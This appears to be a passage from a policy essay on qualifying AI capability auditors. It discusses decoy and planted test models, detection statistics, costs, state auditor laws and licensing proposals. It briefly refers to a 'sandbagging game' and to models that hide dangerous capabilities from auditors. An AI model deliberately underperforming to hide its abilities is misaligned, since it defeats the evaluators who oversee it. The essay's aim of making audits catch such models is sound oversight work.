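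The organiser has to prepare the decoys the same way as the other models, including a similar amount of extra training on something irrelevant. Otherwise, the auditor could pass the test by identifying which models someone had tampered with.

Showing a specificity of 90% with 95% confidence would take another 29 models, all correctly cleared. Specificity affects the value of a negative result less than sensitivity does, so a 70% standard could reasonably be enough. Showing that takes only nine models, all correctly cleared, which would bring the whole test to 38. If an auditor only just met both standards, a negative result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and would lower a 20% probability of danger to 3.4%. With 58 models and 90% specificity, it would lower it to 2.7%, so the extra 20 decoys would make little difference to someone reading a negative result.

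### Cost and leakage

Computing would not be the main expense for short tasks. One set of the UK institute's short cyber tasks costs about $3,600 per model, so testing 38 models would cost roughly $137,000.

Staff time is much scarcer. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models. At that rate, 38 models would take about 1,800 hours, or a year's work for one person. At the European Union's suggested minimum of 20 working days per model, a single team would need more than three years, and the models would be long out of date by then.

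One solution is to test the quick, automated part of an audit on all 38 models and the human part on only a few. Another is to pool results across auditors. If ten auditors each examined five planted models, the organiser would have 50 results. There is currently no figure for sensitivity, and 50 results would be enough for a rough estimate of the field's average, though not of any one auditor's.

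AuditBench shows how much automation can reduce the work of testing an auditor, since its agent could repeat the same investigation thousands of times. People can't do this because they know the answer after the first attempt. But a test of an automated agent qualifies only that agent, with the model and tools it used in the test.

Anyone can download the AuditBench models, which makes them useful for developing tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of them for that purpose. But they are unsuitable for a qualifying test, because auditors could practise on them. An organiser would need to keep its test models private, retire each one after a few uses, and stop auditors from sharing what they found. A test model with a real dangerous ability would also be a security risk, so harmless skills of similar difficulty are preferable wherever they are adequate.

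The anti-doping agency's disguised samples would be valuable here too. A developer could occasionally submit a planted model as if it were about to be released. The auditor would know that this happened but not when, so it would have to treat every audit as a possible test. A trusted outsider would need to hold the answers, since a developer that chose the cases could make them easy for a favoured auditor.

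### What the rules ask of auditors

American governments began to regulate AI auditors in 2026. As of early December, none of the main laws or commitments requires an auditor to show how often it finds a capability in models known to have it.

| Rule or commitment | Timing | What it asks about competence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Technical expertise and an ability to assess risks |
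| California's AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 December 2027; registration compulsory from 2029 | A list of certifications and a written operating procedure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of advanced models |
| White House Accord | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | An independent external auditor, with no stated test of competence |

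California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of the state's laws on 9 September. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The law does not require applicants to submit results from those methods. It also does not require developers to hire a designated auditor, although a court may treat an audit as relevant if someone sues over harm from a model.

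AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. Auditors must also describe the limitations of each audit, as Mondaq explains. An estimate of the audit's sensitivity would fit naturally there, but the law doesn't require one.

SB 813's criteria were originally due by 1 January 2028 and the register by 1 January 2029. On 18 September, Newsom signed an order that brought these deadlines forward to May and December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

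SB 813 lists what the agency must consider "at a minimum", so the agency could still add a proficiency test to its criteria. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the law and whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in August that the bill didn't require auditors to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The final law doesn't require these either. The Alliance concluded that a state scheme was premature, but its objection is also a good reason to use the months before May to design a test.

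Illinois goes further than California by requiring audits of the largest developers. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but few such standards exist for AI. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would have private auditors making highly subjective judgements (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Measuring auditors' performance on known cases would be one way to make those judgements less subjective.

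What these audits cover matters as much as the auditor's qualifications. An Illinois audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and has good internal controls. AB 1405 also concerns controls and processes. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that a developer ran every test its framework promised, even if none of those tests could have detected a dangerous capability.

The White House Accord is similar. Under this voluntary agreement, which six companies signed in September, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters reports that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have a committee of each board review compliance. They have to hire their auditors a month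 before that date.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Several proposals would have someone check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. The lowest tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People without accreditation could still gain experience by doing limited work, such as technical analysis.

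In November, a panel of four experts advising Newsom went further and recommended licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those without enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one. A METR employee had told state senators in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the panel wants independent testing to be compulsory throughout training and use. These are recommendations, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

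In Congress, a draft bill from June would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors, set their qualifications and discipline them. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). In the same analysis, written for SB 813, the committee notes that Anthropic has suggested exploring a licensing system, together with public or pooled funding for evaluators.

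Oversight of AI auditors could follow the example of financial auditing. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors select completed audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion. A similar body for AI audits could reread the transcripts of an audit that found no dangerous capability, looking for refusals, broken tasks and runs that ended too early. This would catch careless work and cost much less than repeating the audit. It would not measure the auditor's detection rate, because the inspectors would not know whether the model had the capability.

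The overseer would therefore need to run proficiency tests as well as inspections. The national AI institutes have the skill to prepare the test models, but the UK institute also audits models, so another body would have to test it.

### Whether strict qualification would shrink the field

The main objection to a demanding test is that there are already too few auditors. Industry groups told California's legislature that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". Latham & Watkins expects even Illinois's looser requirements to reduce the number of candidates significantly in the short term (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

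The arithmetic supports this worry. If the world had 30 auditors, each with a sensitivity of 95%, only about seven would catch 29 of 29 at the first attempt. The rest would lose work because of bad luck.

Whether a smaller field would be worse depends on how good the excluded auditors are. Suppose 100 models need an audit in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A large field could audit all 100, while a small, better qualified one could audit only 30, chosen at random. With a sensitivity of 95%, the small field would catch between five and six dangerous models on average. The large field would catch four if its average sensitivity was 20%, and eight if it was 40%. We can't know which case is closer to reality without measuring the auditors' sensitivity, so even people who oppose a strict pass mark have a reason to want the test.

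A test also doesn't need a pass mark to be useful. If an auditor published its score, readers could put it into the calculation. An auditor with a modest score could still be valuable as a second auditor if it tended to miss different things from the first. Scores could also increase the number of auditors, because a new organisation could prove its ability in months instead of spending years building a reputation.

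One risk of publishing scores is that developers could look for the lowest-scoring auditor the rules allow. Requiring a minimum sensitivity of 60%, shown by catching six of six test cases, would exclude the weakest auditors at little expense, but an auditor with 90% sensitivity would fail that test almost half the time. California could publish scores under SB 813 from 2027 and set a minimum later, once enough auditors have taken the test to show what a good score is.
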